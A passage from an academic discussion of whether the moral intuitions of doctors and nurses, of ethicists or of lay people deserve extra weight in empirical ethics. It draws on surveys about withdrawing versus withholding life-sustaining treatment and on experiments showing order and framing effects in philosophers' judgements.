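The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre offered a different reason to listen to practitioners. He thought every practice has internal goods, which people can achieve only by taking part in it. A chess player could also earn money in other ways, but she can gain the analytic skill, strategic imagination and competitive intensity peculiar to chess only by playing. MacIntyre held that only competent practitioners can fully recognise such goods. Edmund Pellegrino and David Thomasma, who were influenced by him, argued that medicine has its own "internal morality", which comes from the nature of the activity.

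In intensive care, an outsider can count the patients who survive, but an experienced nurse might also recognise that one patient died well and another badly, even if the records show no problems with either death. If MacIntyre is right, an ethicist who has never done the work could leave out a good because she doesn't know it exists.

Musschenga accepts that he can't recognise the internal goods of composing music, because he doesn't compose and knows no similar activity. But he does know other caring practices, as does anyone who has nursed a child or a parent. He also points out that the internal morality of medicine includes norms for how doctors should treat patients. Patients are well placed to notice whether a doctor has listened to them.

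Outsiders have also changed what counts as good medicine. Musschenga cites the sociologist Robert Zussman, who traced present-day medical ethics to values, such as self-determination, that were historically foreign to the medical tradition. Many doctors now seem to have made these values their own, which weakens a reply MacIntyre's followers could make, that the values only restrict doctors from outside and have nothing to do with the internal goods of medicine. *US Physicians' Opinions about Distinctions between Withdrawing and Withholding Life-Sustaining Treatment* (Chung, Yoon and colleagues, 2016) reports a 2010 survey in which 93 per cent of US physicians agreed that doctors should always comply when a competent patient asks them to withdraw life-sustaining treatment. If outsiders helped to teach doctors that, people other than competent practitioners can also see what good medicine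 requires.

### Knowing the facts

Practitioners' clearest advantage is their knowledge of facts and consequences. Musschenga imagines someone with advanced lung cancer whose oncologist invites him to join a trial that the oncologist is running. The patient would sensibly take the information sheet to his general practitioner rather than to a neighbour, even if both were equally impartial, because the general practitioner can recognise what the sheet implies but doesn't state. It is less obvious that he should ask the same doctor whether his dying grandfather ought to have terminal sedation (sedation to unconsciousness). Musschenga thinks the patient would have little reason to if he and the doctor had different moral views.

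Still, people who know different facts often reach different moral verdicts. In *Withholding and withdrawing life-sustaining treatment*, Rydvall and Lynöe (2008) sent a case about a severely ill patient to members of the Swedish public and to intensive-care doctors and neurosurgeons. Among those who replied, 82.3 per cent of the doctors would have withheld treatment, compared with 40.2 per cent of the public. The doctors may have known more about what happens to such patients, or they may have given less weight to a small chance of survival. If knowledge explains the difference, the gap should shrink once the public learns what the doctors know, and the ethicist needs the doctors' information more than their verdicts.

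However, she can't always get the information separately. The neonatal nurses knew things they could not at first put into words, and until the researchers interviewed them, other people could use that knowledge only by trusting the nurses' sense that a baby was ill. A practitioner's moral intuition might also contain unspoken knowledge. That is a good reason to collect such intuitions, and to ask about particular incidents instead of asking practitioners whether they agree with a list of statements.

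Practitioners' experience is a weaker reason to keep giving their moral intuitions extra weight once the reasons behind those intuitions are known. After researchers wrote down the cues that experienced nurses used, they built a programme to teach those cues to new nurses. Similarly, if an ethicist can find the reason behind a nurse's moral intuition, patients and other ethicists can judge that reason for themselves, and it no longer matters much who noticed it first.

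### Finding the exemplars

If only some practitioners are morally wise, an ethicist has to work out which ones. Musschenga returned to this problem in a later chapter, asking whether a reflective equilibrium would be better if its considered judgements had to come from moral experts.

Researchers who study expert intuition usually identify experts by asking their colleagues. Kahneman and Klein accept this if the colleagues agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects objective success. Firefighters might say that a fire would have spread less under one captain than under another, and people can check how far a fire spread. When nurses name the colleague they would most trust with a hard decision, there is no such check, so they may be naming either the wisest person on the ward or the one who usually agrees with them.

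An ethicist can't choose people for having the right views unless she already knows which views are right. She could instead choose them for qualities that tend to improve judgement, such as sensitivity to other people and knowledge of the relevant concepts and policies. Musschenga says that not all physicians have enough of these qualities to count as moral experts in medicine, and that a moral expert doesn't need all of a physician's medical knowledge. That is sensible, but it means choosing people for these qualities rather than for their experience as practitioners. A hospital chaplain or a former patient could meet this standard when a senior consultant doesn't, so an ethicist who relied only on moral experts would still have to look outside the profession.

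### How doctors divide

If work in medicine made doctors' moral intuitions reliable, we would expect experienced doctors to agree with each other more than other people do, at least about medicine. But on some questions they are deeply divided. UChicago Medicine's *Conscience, religion alter how doctors tell patients about options* (2007) describes a survey by Farr Curlin and his colleagues at the University of Chicago, to which 1,144 of 2,000 US physicians in all specialties replied. Of those who replied, 17 per cent objected to terminal sedation, 42 per cent to prescribing birth control to teenagers without parental consent, and 52 per cent to abortion after failed contraception.

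The doctors also disagreed about what a doctor should do when a patient asks for a legal procedure the doctor objects to. Eighty-six per cent thought the doctor must present all the options, and 71 per cent thought the doctor must refer the patient to someone who does not object. Men, religious doctors and doctors who objected to the controversial practices were less likely to accept either duty.

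If there is a correct answer about abortion after failed contraception, about half of these doctors got it wrong. That doesn't show that experience is useless, because Curlin and his colleagues chose practices they knew were controversial and asked doctors in every specialty, including many who presumably had little to do with any of them. A dermatologist, for example, has no more experience of terminal sedation than most lay people. But the doctors' sex and religion predicted their answers, and neither comes from practising medicine, which is awkward for the argument from moral wisdom.

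*Spanning our differences* (Antiel, Humeniuk and Tilburt, 2014) reports a similar pattern among 1,032 US physicians. A third had no moral objection to helping a terminally ill patient hasten her own death, a third objected moderately and a third strongly. The physicians also rated how much care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity mattered to them in deciding what is right. Strong objectors differed most from non-objectors on sanctity, by 1.2 points on a six-point scale, and the gap was the same for abortion after the diagnosis of a chromosomal defect. Doctors seem to disagree about these issues for much the same reasons as other people. In an earlier study of more than 10,000 US adults, cited in the paper, concern for sanctity was also the best predictor of disapproval on issues such as abortion and euthanasia.

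Musschenga holds that a professional's moral expertise always belongs to some moral tradition. He allows that a doctor whose outlook he doesn't share may still be an expert within her own tradition. But an ethicist who gives extra weight to doctors' intuitions about euthanasia also gives extra weight to whichever traditions happen to be common among doctors in her country, and it is hard to think of an epistemic reason for doing that.

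### Is withdrawing treatment worse than withholding it?

The ventilator question is a fairer test. Many doctors have to stop treatments as part of their work, while most lay people never do, and many doctors disagree with the ethicists and the guidelines on this question. Chung and colleagues surveyed 1,880 eligible physicians, and 1,156 replied. Of these, 61 per cent found withdrawing life-sustaining treatment psychologically harder than withholding it, and 59 per cent thought it typically more ethically problematic.

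Doctors elsewhere have given very different answers. *Attitudes, beliefs, and practices toward end-of-life care among physicians in sub-Saharan Africa* reports that only 21 per cent of the doctors surveyed agreed that there is no ethical difference between forgoing life support and stopping it. Yet 47 per cent agreed that a consensus was emerging among ethicists that there is none, so at least a quarter apparently thought ethicists were converging on a view they did not share. By contrast, *Swedish Intensive Care Physicians' Attitudes Towards Withholding or Withdrawing Life‐Sustaining Treatment* (Ahlerup, Malmgren and colleagues, 2026) reports that 89 per cent of the physicians who answered a survey about critically ill children saw no ethical difference. Only 55 of the 360 physicians who were sent the survey completed it, so the figure may not be typical even of Sweden.

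These differences suggest that law, religion and training affect what doctors think about withdrawing treatment. Three-quarters of the intensivists in *Withholding and withdrawal of life-sustaining treatments in intensive care units in Lebanon* found withdrawing treatment harder than withholding it. Some gave a moral reason, that withdrawing is a more active step and could amount to a form of euthanasia. Others mentioned legal trouble and how the family and society might see it. A doctor who fears a lawsuit has a good reason to hesitate, but her fear is not evidence that withdrawing treatment is wrong. The Swedish doctors may have applied the equivalence thesis as they learned it in training. If so, their answers are not evidence for the thesis by Rawls's test.

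#### The case for insight

Lars Ursin, who wants the guidelines rewritten, thinks that clinicians have noticed real differences between withdrawing and withholding treatment. *Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* attributes three arguments to him. A doctor who withdraws a treatment causes what she would only let happen by withholding it. A patient already receiving a treatment has made plans that depend on it. And a doctor who starts a treatment takes on a responsibility she cannot simply give up.

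*Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* answers with the invented case of Theo, a baby with a genetic disorder. He qualifies for a scarce and expensive drug, but a month after starting it he suffers a severe brain injury and no longer meets the criteria. Theo has made no plans that depend on the drug. His doctors were responsible for him before he started it and still will be if they stop it. The article adds that most legal systems treat stopping a treatment as an omission.

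The article allows four kinds of exception. The patient's prognosis may have changed since treatment began. The patient or family may accept withholding but not withdrawal. The treatment may have become the patient's own, like an artificial leg. Or stopping may mean operating on the patient against his will, for example to remove a pacemaker. The article says that other things are not equal in these cases, so they don't refute the equivalence thesis.

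Even if clinicians have noticed something real, people outside medicine may notice it too. *Withdrawing or withholding treatments in health care rationing* reports interviews with physicians and representatives of patient organisations about treatments that a health system could not afford for everyone. The two groups described largely similar experiences, and people in both found that withdrawing and withholding could be equally or unequally problematic, depending on the circumstances. *Nuanced Public Support for Rationing Treatments by Withdrawing and Withholding* reports that members of the public thought withholding was worse in four of eleven circumstances and withdrawing worse in two. They may have thought withholding was worse in those four because a patient who starts a treatment at least finds out whether it works. That is a good reason, and people can understand it without working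 in medicine.

#### The case for bias

The article about Theo uses the term "withdrawal aversion" for a non-rational preference for withholding treatment over withdrawing it. It connects this with status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they are, and loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than never having had it. If doctors have withdrawal aversion, they may continue treatments that harm patients, or refuse to start treatments that could have helped because they expect to find it too hard to stop.

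The article's other case concerns Paula, a very premature baby whose parents would have refused resuscitation if given time to think. A week later her prognosis is the same, and they ask the doctors to stop treatment. The doctors refuse, although they would have been willing to withhold it at birth. The article argues that doctors who reason like this might feel justified in leaving Paula's ventilator disconnected if it came loose by accident, even though they would not disconnect it themselves, which does seem absurd.

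*Why do physicians prefer to withdraw some forms of life support* asked 456 internists to rank eight treatments by how willing they would be to withdraw them. The internists preferred to stop treatments that were scarce, expensive, high-technology or "unnatural", and those whose withdrawal would lead to a rapid death. Scarcity might be a good reason, since someone else could use the treatment, but it is hard to see why it should matter that a treatment is unnatural. The internists were also more reluctant to stop continuous treatments than intermittent ones. They would presumably be less troubled by the imaginary ventilator with the midnight timer than by an ordinary one, even though the patient would die in both cases.

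*Withdrawal Aversion and the Equivalence Test* proposes that doctors check themselves by imagining that they had known at the start what they know now. If they would have withheld the treatment then, they should be prepared to withdraw it today. The doctor in the ventilator case would have withheld it, so the test implies she should be willing to switch it off. But the test accounts only for what she has learned about the patient and leaves out what the team has done since the first day, including its promise to continue. It can expose a bias when nothing else has changed, but doctors can't use it to find out whether anything else has changed.

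#### What experience does to the intuition

Chung and colleagues also found that physicians in end-of-life specialties, and those with more experience of caring for dying patients, were less likely to see a psychological or ethical difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment. This is a problem for anyone who defends the distinction by appealing to practitioners' experience. If experience makes intuitions about dying patients more reliable, the views of the most experienced physicians support the ethicists' equivalence thesis.

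A defender of the distinction could reply that these physicians are so used to withdrawal that they no longer notice what is wrong with it, or that doctors troubled by it avoid end-of-life work. How researchers measure experience also matters. *Physician characteristics associated with decisions to withdraw life support*, based on replies from 485 internists in Pennsylvania, reports that doctors were more willing to withdraw life support if they spent more time in clinical practice, but also if they were young. All of these researchers surveyed doctors at a single point in their careers. To find out whether experience changes the intuition, they would have to ask the same doctors in their first year on a ward and again ten years later, and keep track of those who left.

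## Are experienced or trained judges less swayed by irrelevant factors?

Suppose an ethicist asks a doctor whether to keep a patient on a ventilator when one in ten such patients survives. A week later he asks her about a similar patient, but says that nine in ten die. The odds are the same, so if she says yes the first time and no the second, she has shown a framing effect, a change in judgement caused only by the wording of a case. An order effect is a change caused only by the order in which someone sees several cases. Researchers can detect both effects without knowing which judgement is right.

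If irrelevant factors swayed practitioners or ethicists less than lay people, that would be a reason to give their intuitions more weight. If the effects are about the same size, that reason disappears, though a nurse may still know facts that a lay person doesn't. Researchers have mostly tested philosophers, so the results apply most directly to ethicists and only indirectly to doctors and nurses.

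### The expertise defence

By about 2010, experiments had shown that order, wording and other apparently irrelevant details affect people's moral judgements. But almost all the participants were lay people, mostly American undergraduates. Some philosophers replied that these results don't carry over to trained judges, who can be expected to resist such influences. This reply is now known as the expertise defence. Horvath (2022), in *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy*, draws a comparison with physics, where nobody worries about what lay people find intuitive. Defenders also say that philosophers are practised at spotting ambiguities and at telling which details of a case matter.

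Critics doubted that philosophers get the right kind of practice to develop expert intuitions. A philosopher who misjudges a hypothetical case seldom finds out, so her training lacks the feedback that Kahneman and Klein thought intuitive expertise usually needs. Critics and defenders of philosophers' expertise disagreed about who had the burden of proof but agreed that experiments on philosophers could settle the matter.

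### Order effects in philosophers

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning*, a philosopher and a psychologist, ran one of the first such experiments. They compared philosophers with academics in other fields and with people who had no advanced degree, using three kinds of case:

- A runaway vehicle will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one person (Switch) or pushes one person into its path (Push).
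- Someone snatches a life preserver from a drowning person, or fails to offer him one.
- Two people drive drunk in the same way, but only one of them kills somebody.

All three groups showed order effects of similar size. For example, people were more likely to judge Switch and Push morally equivalent if they saw Push first, even if they were philosophers with a doctorate and a specialisation in ethics. The life-preserver cases are closest to the ventilator question, because snatching a life preserver resembles withdrawing treatment and failing to offer one resembles withholding treatment.

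Participants then said whether they accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. Among philosophers, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine after one order of the vehicle cases and 46 per cent after the other. The order made no such difference to non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggested that philosophers might be especially good at rationalising, because they brought their principles into line with verdicts that the order had already distorted. That would be a serious problem for reflective equilibrium, since a person could make her beliefs fully coherent and only spread the error. For a principle about acts and omissions, however, order affected only the non-philosophers.

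### Trying to make the effects go away

*Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2015) tested philosophers under conditions meant to help them do better. The study recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them with doctorates, and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects, so even the "lay" group was highly educated. Everyone rated Switch and one other case, either Push or Drop, in which the agent pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), with 4 as neutral.

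The average rating of Switch was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, so the same act went from slightly good to slightly bad. This was a medium-sized effect (a standardised difference of 0.62), larger than the effects on Drop (0.31) and Push (0.18). The share of participants who gave Switch and Push the same rating was 24 per cent when Switch came first and 45 per cent when Push came first. The order effects were not significantly smaller among philosophers than among other people, and the study was large enough that it would very probably have detected even a small difference in the ratings.

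The second test was a framing problem devised by Kahneman and his fellow psychologist Amos Tversky. A disease is expected to kill 800 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, and the second has a one-in-four chance of saving everyone and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody. Some participants read this version, and others read about the same programmes in terms of how many people would die. Among philosophers, 32 per cent chose the second programme when the wording was about lives saved and 79 per cent when it was about deaths. The figures for non-philosophers were 43 and 83 per cent.

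These participants were arguably being reasonable. If "200 people will be saved" means at least 200, and "600 will die" means at least 600, the certain option is better under the first description. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that people should then have answered the same way when the problem came second, since the wording was the same. But their answers moved towards an even split after they had seen a similar problem with the opposite wording. Philosophers who knew about framing effects should also have realised that the numbers were meant to be exact.

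Half of the participants had to wait fifteen seconds before answering each question, and were told to think of arguments on both sides and consider how they would respond if the case were described differently. They spent about twice as long as the others on the vehicle cases and were less likely to rate the two cases equivalently (39 per cent compared with 54). So thinking longer changed people's answers, but it didn't reduce the order or framing effects.

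Expertise made no detectable difference either. A fifth of the philosophers claimed expertise on the trolley problem (the vehicle cases) and the doctrine of double effect, and two-fifths said they had held a stable opinion about them before the experiment. Neither group showed smaller order effects than other philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two vehicle cases equivalently when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second, a bigger shift than among the other philosophers. But the comparison included only 99 specialists, and the difference between them and the others could easily be due to chance. These results are good evidence that expertise doesn't remove order effects, but weaker evidence that it doesn't slightly reduce them.

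The finding about principles held up less well. This time 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine of double effect when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, almost no difference. The new questionnaire also used different cases, so the first result may have depended on details of the earlier design. It is too early to conclude that ethicists' principles are mostly rationalisations of whichever case they read first.

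### "Would you?" and "Should Jim?"

In *Moral intuitions*, Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) tested whether moral judgments depend on who performs the act. In one case, adapted from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers but will release nineteen if a visitor shoots the other. Some participants read that they were the visitor, and others that the visitor was called Jim. The second case was a version of Switch, for which the researchers took the figures for undergraduates from an earlier study.

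| Question | Group | Said yes about themselves | Said yes about someone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the visitor obliged to shoot one villager? | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| Is it permissible to divert the trolley? | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Philosophers were as inconsistent as students, but in the opposite direction. If the result were solid, it would suggest a strange kind of expertise, which reversed a bias without reducing it.

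But the samples were small, with 62 philosophers in one experiment and 49 in the other, and were not limited to ethicists. Tobia and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't count against someone who claims expertise only for ethicists. More importantly, a later and much larger experiment did not find the effect in philosophers or lay people. The study by Tobia and colleagues is therefore a poor reason to think that ethicists are biased.

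### Where philosophers did better

Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann ran that larger experiment. They and a colleague had previously tested whether irrelevant options change people's judgements about Push. Horvath reports that ethicists judged pushing and doing nothing differently depending on whether they first saw those two options alone or with four others added, while lay people showed no significant effect.

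Horvath and Wiegmann's later study, *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared moral philosophers with lay people on five known biases. In one scenario, a shark is heading for five swimmers. Carl can divert it by making loud noises, but then it will kill a fisherman. Participants said how far they agreed that Carl should do this, "which will result in" either the five swimmers being saved or the fisherman being killed. The wording significantly affected lay people's answers but not philosophers'.

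A version of the disease problem produced the largest effect in the study, and it affected philosophers too. Across all five scenarios, the manipulations influenced both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat larger in lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

One of the researchers behind the shark result acknowledged that the effect on lay people would no longer be significant after correcting for the five scenarios tested, though he would bet that it is real. Finding a significant effect in one group but not in another also doesn't establish that the groups differ. Horvath describes a study by Guido Löhr that also suggests philosophers have an advantage. It used a thought experiment about a machine that gives people any experiences they like. Philosophers answered different versions of it somewhat more consistently than lay people did, although 29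 per cent of the philosophers still contradicted themselves.

Ethicists may resist some irrelevant factors slightly better than lay people do, but Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell which ones by reflection alone. An ethicist who wants her intuitions to count for more on this ground would need evidence about the kind of case she is judging, not just a doctorate in moral philosophy.

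### What the tests may miss

The philosopher Regina Rini, in *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, thinks the experiments of 2012 and 2013 left the question open. She finds it odd that the order of the cases affected philosophers' answers at all. Someone who has taught the trolley problem for ten years already has an answer and can just repeat it in a survey, even if some bias first led her to it.

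Rini considers four explanations. Some participants may not really have been experts, some may have rushed through the survey without recognising the cases, and some may never have formed a view. None of these would show that philosophers reason badly when they are doing philosophy. The fourth is that philosophers' views were unstable over time, which would threaten the expertise defence only if they didn't realise it. A philosopher who knows that she wavers about trolleys can decline to treat her latest verdict as a considered judgement. Rini cites a study by Jennifer Cole Wright in which order had less effect on the judgements lay people felt confident about, so people may have some idea of which intuitions to distrust.

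The 2015 experiment partly addresses this, since philosophers who said their opinions were stable still showed the effects, as did those who had to stop and think. But Rini recommends testing the same people again months later, which Schwitzgebel and Cushman didn't do. She also recommends asking people how confident they are and letting them say they have no settled view.

Rini stresses that the order of the cases seems to have affected only a minority of philosophers. For judgments about the doctrine of double effect in the 2012 study, she puts the share at 34 per cent of ethics specialists. The real share could be higher, because figures like this come from comparing two groups who saw the cases in different orders, and people who shift in opposite directions cancel each other out. Rini also concedes that individual philosophers can't tell by introspection whether they are in the affected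 minority.

Her more important point is that having better intuitions is different from using them better. An ethicist might be as prone to order effects as anyone else when she first reads a case, but notice the problem during the months she spends writing a paper about it. There is some evidence that philosophers reason better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention one study in which philosophers did unusually well on simple math problems designed to prompt a quick wrong answer, and another in which philosophy graduate students were much better than comparison groups at evaluating arguments. Training may not fully explain these results, since people who already reason well may be more likely to take up philosophy.

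Horvath, who calls expert intuition in philosophy "largely a myth", thinks philosophers should rely on arguments instead. He argues that they usually do, since they give reasons for their verdicts on cases. The ethicist in the ventilator case gave a reason when she brought up the midnight timer, so the doctor could judge for herself whether the timer made a difference instead of having to trust the ethicist's intuition. Some of an argument's premises may also rest on intuitions, but other people can see what those premises are.

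This fits one part of NE-RE quite well. If ethicists are better at reasoning than at having intuitions, it makes sense for them to do the reasoning and collect intuitions from other people. But this doesn't show that those people should be practitioners.

### Doctors and patients

In *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies* (1982), Barbara McNeil and her colleagues asked radiologists, clinic patients and graduate students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Surgery gave patients a better chance of living for several years, but some would die during or soon after the operation. All three groups were more likely to choose surgery when they read how many patients would live than when they read how many would die, and the wording swayed the doctors no less than the patients.

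This is a medical choice, not a moral one. Participants weighed an early risk of death against a better chance of survival later, and didn't have to say whether an act was wrong. A radiologist might be swayed by how survival figures are worded and still have steady views about lying to patients. But many moral decisions in hospitals, including whether to continue ventilation, depend on such figures, and a doctor can't judge those cases well if the wording changes how good the odds seem to her.

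Experience with risk doesn't seem to help much in other professions either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a study in which intelligence analysts were more likely than college students to show a framing effect in the disease problem. They also cite a review of many framing studies, which found no significant difference between types of participant.

Horvath describes a study in which the order of chess problems affected masters but not grandmasters. He suggests that people may become immune to such effects only at a very high level of skill, which in chess takes years of clear and rapid feedback. If that is right, nurses and doctors are more likely to become immune in diagnosis than on moral questions, where such feedback is rare.

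None of these studies tested practitioners and lay people on moral cases from the practitioners' own work. Researchers could do this for the ventilator question by asking new nurses, experienced nurses and relatives of former patients to judge one case of withdrawal and one of withholding. Half of each group would see withdrawal first. If order affected the experienced nurses least, even after the researchers accounted for nurses who had left the job, van Thiel and van Delden would have a new kind of evidence for moral wisdom.

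### Stability and accuracy

A person's moral judgments can be stable but wrong. A doctor who thinks that nobody over seventy should have a ventilator will give the same answer however the cases are worded or ordered. The British doctors who presumably condemned homosexuality in 1983 would probably have passed a framing test too. Instability is more informative than stability, because if someone gives opposite verdicts on the same case, at least one of them must be mistaken.

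Even then, a change of mind isn't always a sign of bias. Someone who sees Push first may become more critical of Switch because she notices that it also involves killing a person. Comparing cases in this way is part of reflective equilibrium. But if she is learning from the comparison, she should reach the same view whichever case she sees first, once she has thought about both and had a chance to revise her answers.

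Two groups could also be equally prone to bias and still differ in accuracy. Tobia and colleagues allow that philosophers' intuitions might be much more reliable when no bias is at work, but they want evidence. Horvath proposes, as a minimal test, that if philosophers were masters of moral intuition as grandmasters are of chess, their verdicts should at least be very different from lay people's. In the experiments, they mostly weren't. This is a fair objection to claims of mastery, but the test wouldn't help much with practitioners. Their verdicts do sometimes differ sharply from the public's, as the Swedish doctors' did, but a large difference doesn't show which group is right.

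The experiments also use cases that are far from daily practice, such as diverting a runaway vehicle, and participants know nothing about the people on the track. A nurse who has looked after a patient for three weeks knows much more about the case than a questionnaire could tell her, so a change of wording may affect her less. But she may also be swayed by tiredness or by another patient's recent death. Hospital staff also meet cases in a particular order and hear them described in particular words, and researchers would need to study decisions in hospitals to find out how much this matters.

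An ethicist who collects intuitions can run some checks on them herself. She can put each case to nurses and relatives in two wordings, vary the order, and ask some of them again a month later. If a verdict keeps changing, she has reason to give it less weight, whether it came from a consultant or a patient's daughter.

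## What can lay people's judgements add?

Suppose the ethicist studying the ventilator question has interviewed forty intensive-care nurses and is deciding whether to also ask people outside the ward. The experiments on philosophers gave little reason to think that training makes moral intuitions much steadier, so she can't dismiss lay people's judgements as unusually unsteady. But that alone is a weak reason to ask for them, because they might be as steady as the nurses' and still tell her nothing new.

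### No exclusion without a reason

The most basic argument for asking lay people is parity. If the nurses' intuitions are evidence because the cases seem a certain way to people who have thought about them, then the intuitions of a bus driver who has thought about them are evidence too. An ethicist who counts the nurses' intuitions but not the bus driver's needs a reason for the difference.

Defenders of practitioners point out that a nurse knows more of the facts than a bus driver does. That is a good reason to distrust the bus driver's verdict on whether a patient should have another week of treatment. It is a much weaker reason to ignore his view on breaking a promise to a patient, since he has been making and keeping promises for as long as she has. So the nurse's knowledge justifies giving lay judgements less weight on some questions, but not excluding them altogether.

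Ethicists can screen everyone in the same way to address the further concern that parity lets in too many people, including the prejudiced and those who answer without reading the question. This would exclude a careless nurse but not an attentive bus driver, so the need for screening doesn't justify choosing people by occupation.

However, parity shows only that the bus driver's judgement is admissible. If he would say what the nurses say, and for the same reasons, interviewing him would not be worth the time. A stronger case for lay people has to show that they can contribute something practitioners and ethicists can't easily supply themselves.

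### Judgements that don't come from a principle

Baderin argues that lay people have an advantage over philosophers because they know less philosophy. Rawls excluded verdicts that a judge reached by consciously applying a principle, since such verdicts can't support the principle. Baderin thinks this doesn't go far enough, because people can apply a principle without noticing. An ethicist who has taught the equivalence thesis for ten years may imagine a doctor switching off a ventilator, feel that nothing is wrong, and sincerely report that feeling as an intuition.

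She gives three reasons to expect this of philosophers. They know how a case bears on the principles under debate. They may have an emotional or professional stake in one of those principles. They may also have an unusual temperament. She cites a study by Jonathan Livengood and colleagues in which philosophers were more likely than equally educated people to question what seems obvious. This habit is useful in most of philosophy, but it interferes when they have to say how a case seems.

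Scientists sometimes ask people who don't know the aim of an experiment to classify its observations, so that hopes for a particular result don't affect the data. Baderin, who takes the comparison from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, says lay people could do the same for thought experiments. Philosophers who work on other subjects would do this better than specialists but, in her view, not as well as the public. The ethicist may need such people more than once, because each new principle has implications for cases that nobody has judged yet.

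The order effects in philosophers are a problem for this argument. If ethicists' principles controlled their verdicts, the verdicts should have stayed the same whichever case came first. Baderin replies that unstable verdicts show only that principles don't always override other distortions. That is fair, but it leaves open how strongly principles influence verdicts. Apart from the study of temperament, her most direct evidence is an analysis by Bryce Huebner and Marc Hauser, who showed that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson let her principles govern how she treated cases about altruistic self-sacrifice. That analysis covers one philosopher's work on one problem, so it doesn't show how common this is.

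Lay people have principles too. A woman whose church taught her that only God may end a life might apply that rule to the ventilator as directly as an ethicist applies the equivalence thesis. Baderin accepts that lay people have reasons in mind when they judge, and claims only that they don't know the main positions in the philosophical debate and aren't committed to a systematic view. So their judgements are most independent of principles that few people outside philosophy have heard of, probably including the equivalence thesis, and less independent of familiar ones like "keep your promises".

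A judgement that is free of theory can still be poor. Jeanine Weekes Schroer and Robert Schroer worry that people without philosophical training answer the wrong question. When asked whether a man is morally responsible for a crime, they might instead say whether the state should punish him. Lay people may also refuse to accept a case as described, for example by doubting that one man's body would stop the vehicle in Push. Baderin thinks researchers can reduce both problems by wording cases carefully and leaving out people who misunderstood them. She also doubts that philosophers are much better at having intuitions about the exact question asked. A philosopher may understand the difference between what is just and what is right but have only one reaction to a case.

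In medicine, it may be sensible to refuse to accept the details of a hypothetical case. If a lay reader is told that a patient "will not recover" and wonders how the doctors can be so sure, that question also matters on a real ward. An ethicist who excludes the reader's answer because the reader misunderstood the exercise should at least record the question.

### Practitioners and their codes

Baderin compares lay people with philosophers and doesn't discuss doctors or nurses. But practitioners also learn principles during their training, and these may affect their intuitions in the same way. The Swedish doctors who saw no difference between withdrawing and withholding treatment may have been repeating what they were taught. When nearly all the US physicians in a survey agreed that doctors should always stop life-sustaining treatment if a competent patient asks, many of them may have been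 repeating the rule about patient autonomy, in which case their agreement would add little support for that rule.

Some practitioners, however, disagree with their training. The US physicians who thought withdrawing treatment was typically more ethically problematic than withholding it can't have learned this from guidance that denies it. Their view may still come from the maxim "first, do no harm" or a fear of lawsuits, but an ethicist can rule out the most obvious source. For the same reason, the ethicist should take notice when a nurse who normally follows her professional code objects to what it requires in one case.

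A professional code also compromises practitioners' judgements only on the matters it covers. An ethicist testing a rule about consent that every nurse has to learn would do better to ask people who have never studied it. But most nurses will never have heard of a philosopher's theory of how much responsibility a person has for things she merely allows, so their judgements are about as independent of that theory as a bus driver's. The independence argument therefore counts against practitioners when the ethicist is testing their profession's own principles. This is a serious limitation for NE-RE, because an ethicist who uses it to examine a practice will often be testing those principles.

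### Blind spots

Philosophers are an unusual group, and Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue that evidence about the public's views can help to correct philosophers' biases. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed people about what it means to be badly off. Baderin agrees that such evidence can help to correct bias. She says that when philosophers find that most people disagree with them, they have to consider whether their own interests or social position shaped their view.

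Lay people's judgements can help reveal when a consensus among practitioners may reflect their own interests. Suppose an ethicist asks whether medical students may practise an internal examination on an anaesthetised patient without asking her first. Senior doctors might see little wrong with it, because they learned that way and have students to train. Many patients might be horrified. If the ethicist had asked only doctors, she would have found a consensus and had no reason to suspect that it served their interests.

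Lay people have interests and prejudices too, and a disagreement between two groups doesn't show which is biased. Perhaps the patients are squeamish and would change their minds if they knew how hard it is to learn the examination in other ways. The ethicist has to investigate, and a survey can help somewhat. Baderin points out that if answers to a question vary strongly with social class, researchers should ask whether self-interest is affecting them. A philosopher can't discover that kind of pattern by examining only her own mind.

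Daniels and Scanlon, who see reflective equilibrium as something each person does alone, suggest that people could compare their results afterwards. Baderin doubts that they would still be working alone. Nobody ever completes a reflective equilibrium, so it is unclear when the comparison should start. Two people who disagree will also want to know why, and to find out they have to compare their beliefs piece by piece. They are then using each other's judgements, which the individual version was supposed to avoid. This is a good objection, but it leaves open whom people should compare results with. Two philosophers from similar backgrounds could compare theirs and keep all the prejudices they share.

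### Convictions that have survived challenges

Baderin also draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who argues that a shared conviction has more "staying power" than an idiosyncratic one. People have different experiences and commitments, so a conviction that many of them hold has probably withstood a wider range of challenges.

For example, four people might all believe that doctors should never switch off a ventilator without telling the family first. One is an intensive-care nurse who has watched families break down at the news. Another spent a month on a ventilator and remembers little of it. A third agreed to let doctors switch off her mother's ventilator and still has nightmares about the conversation. The fourth is an accountant who has never been inside an intensive-care unit. The nurse and the daughter have each had good reason to wonder whether it would be kinder to say nothing,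 and neither changed her mind. Their agreement is better evidence than either opinion alone.

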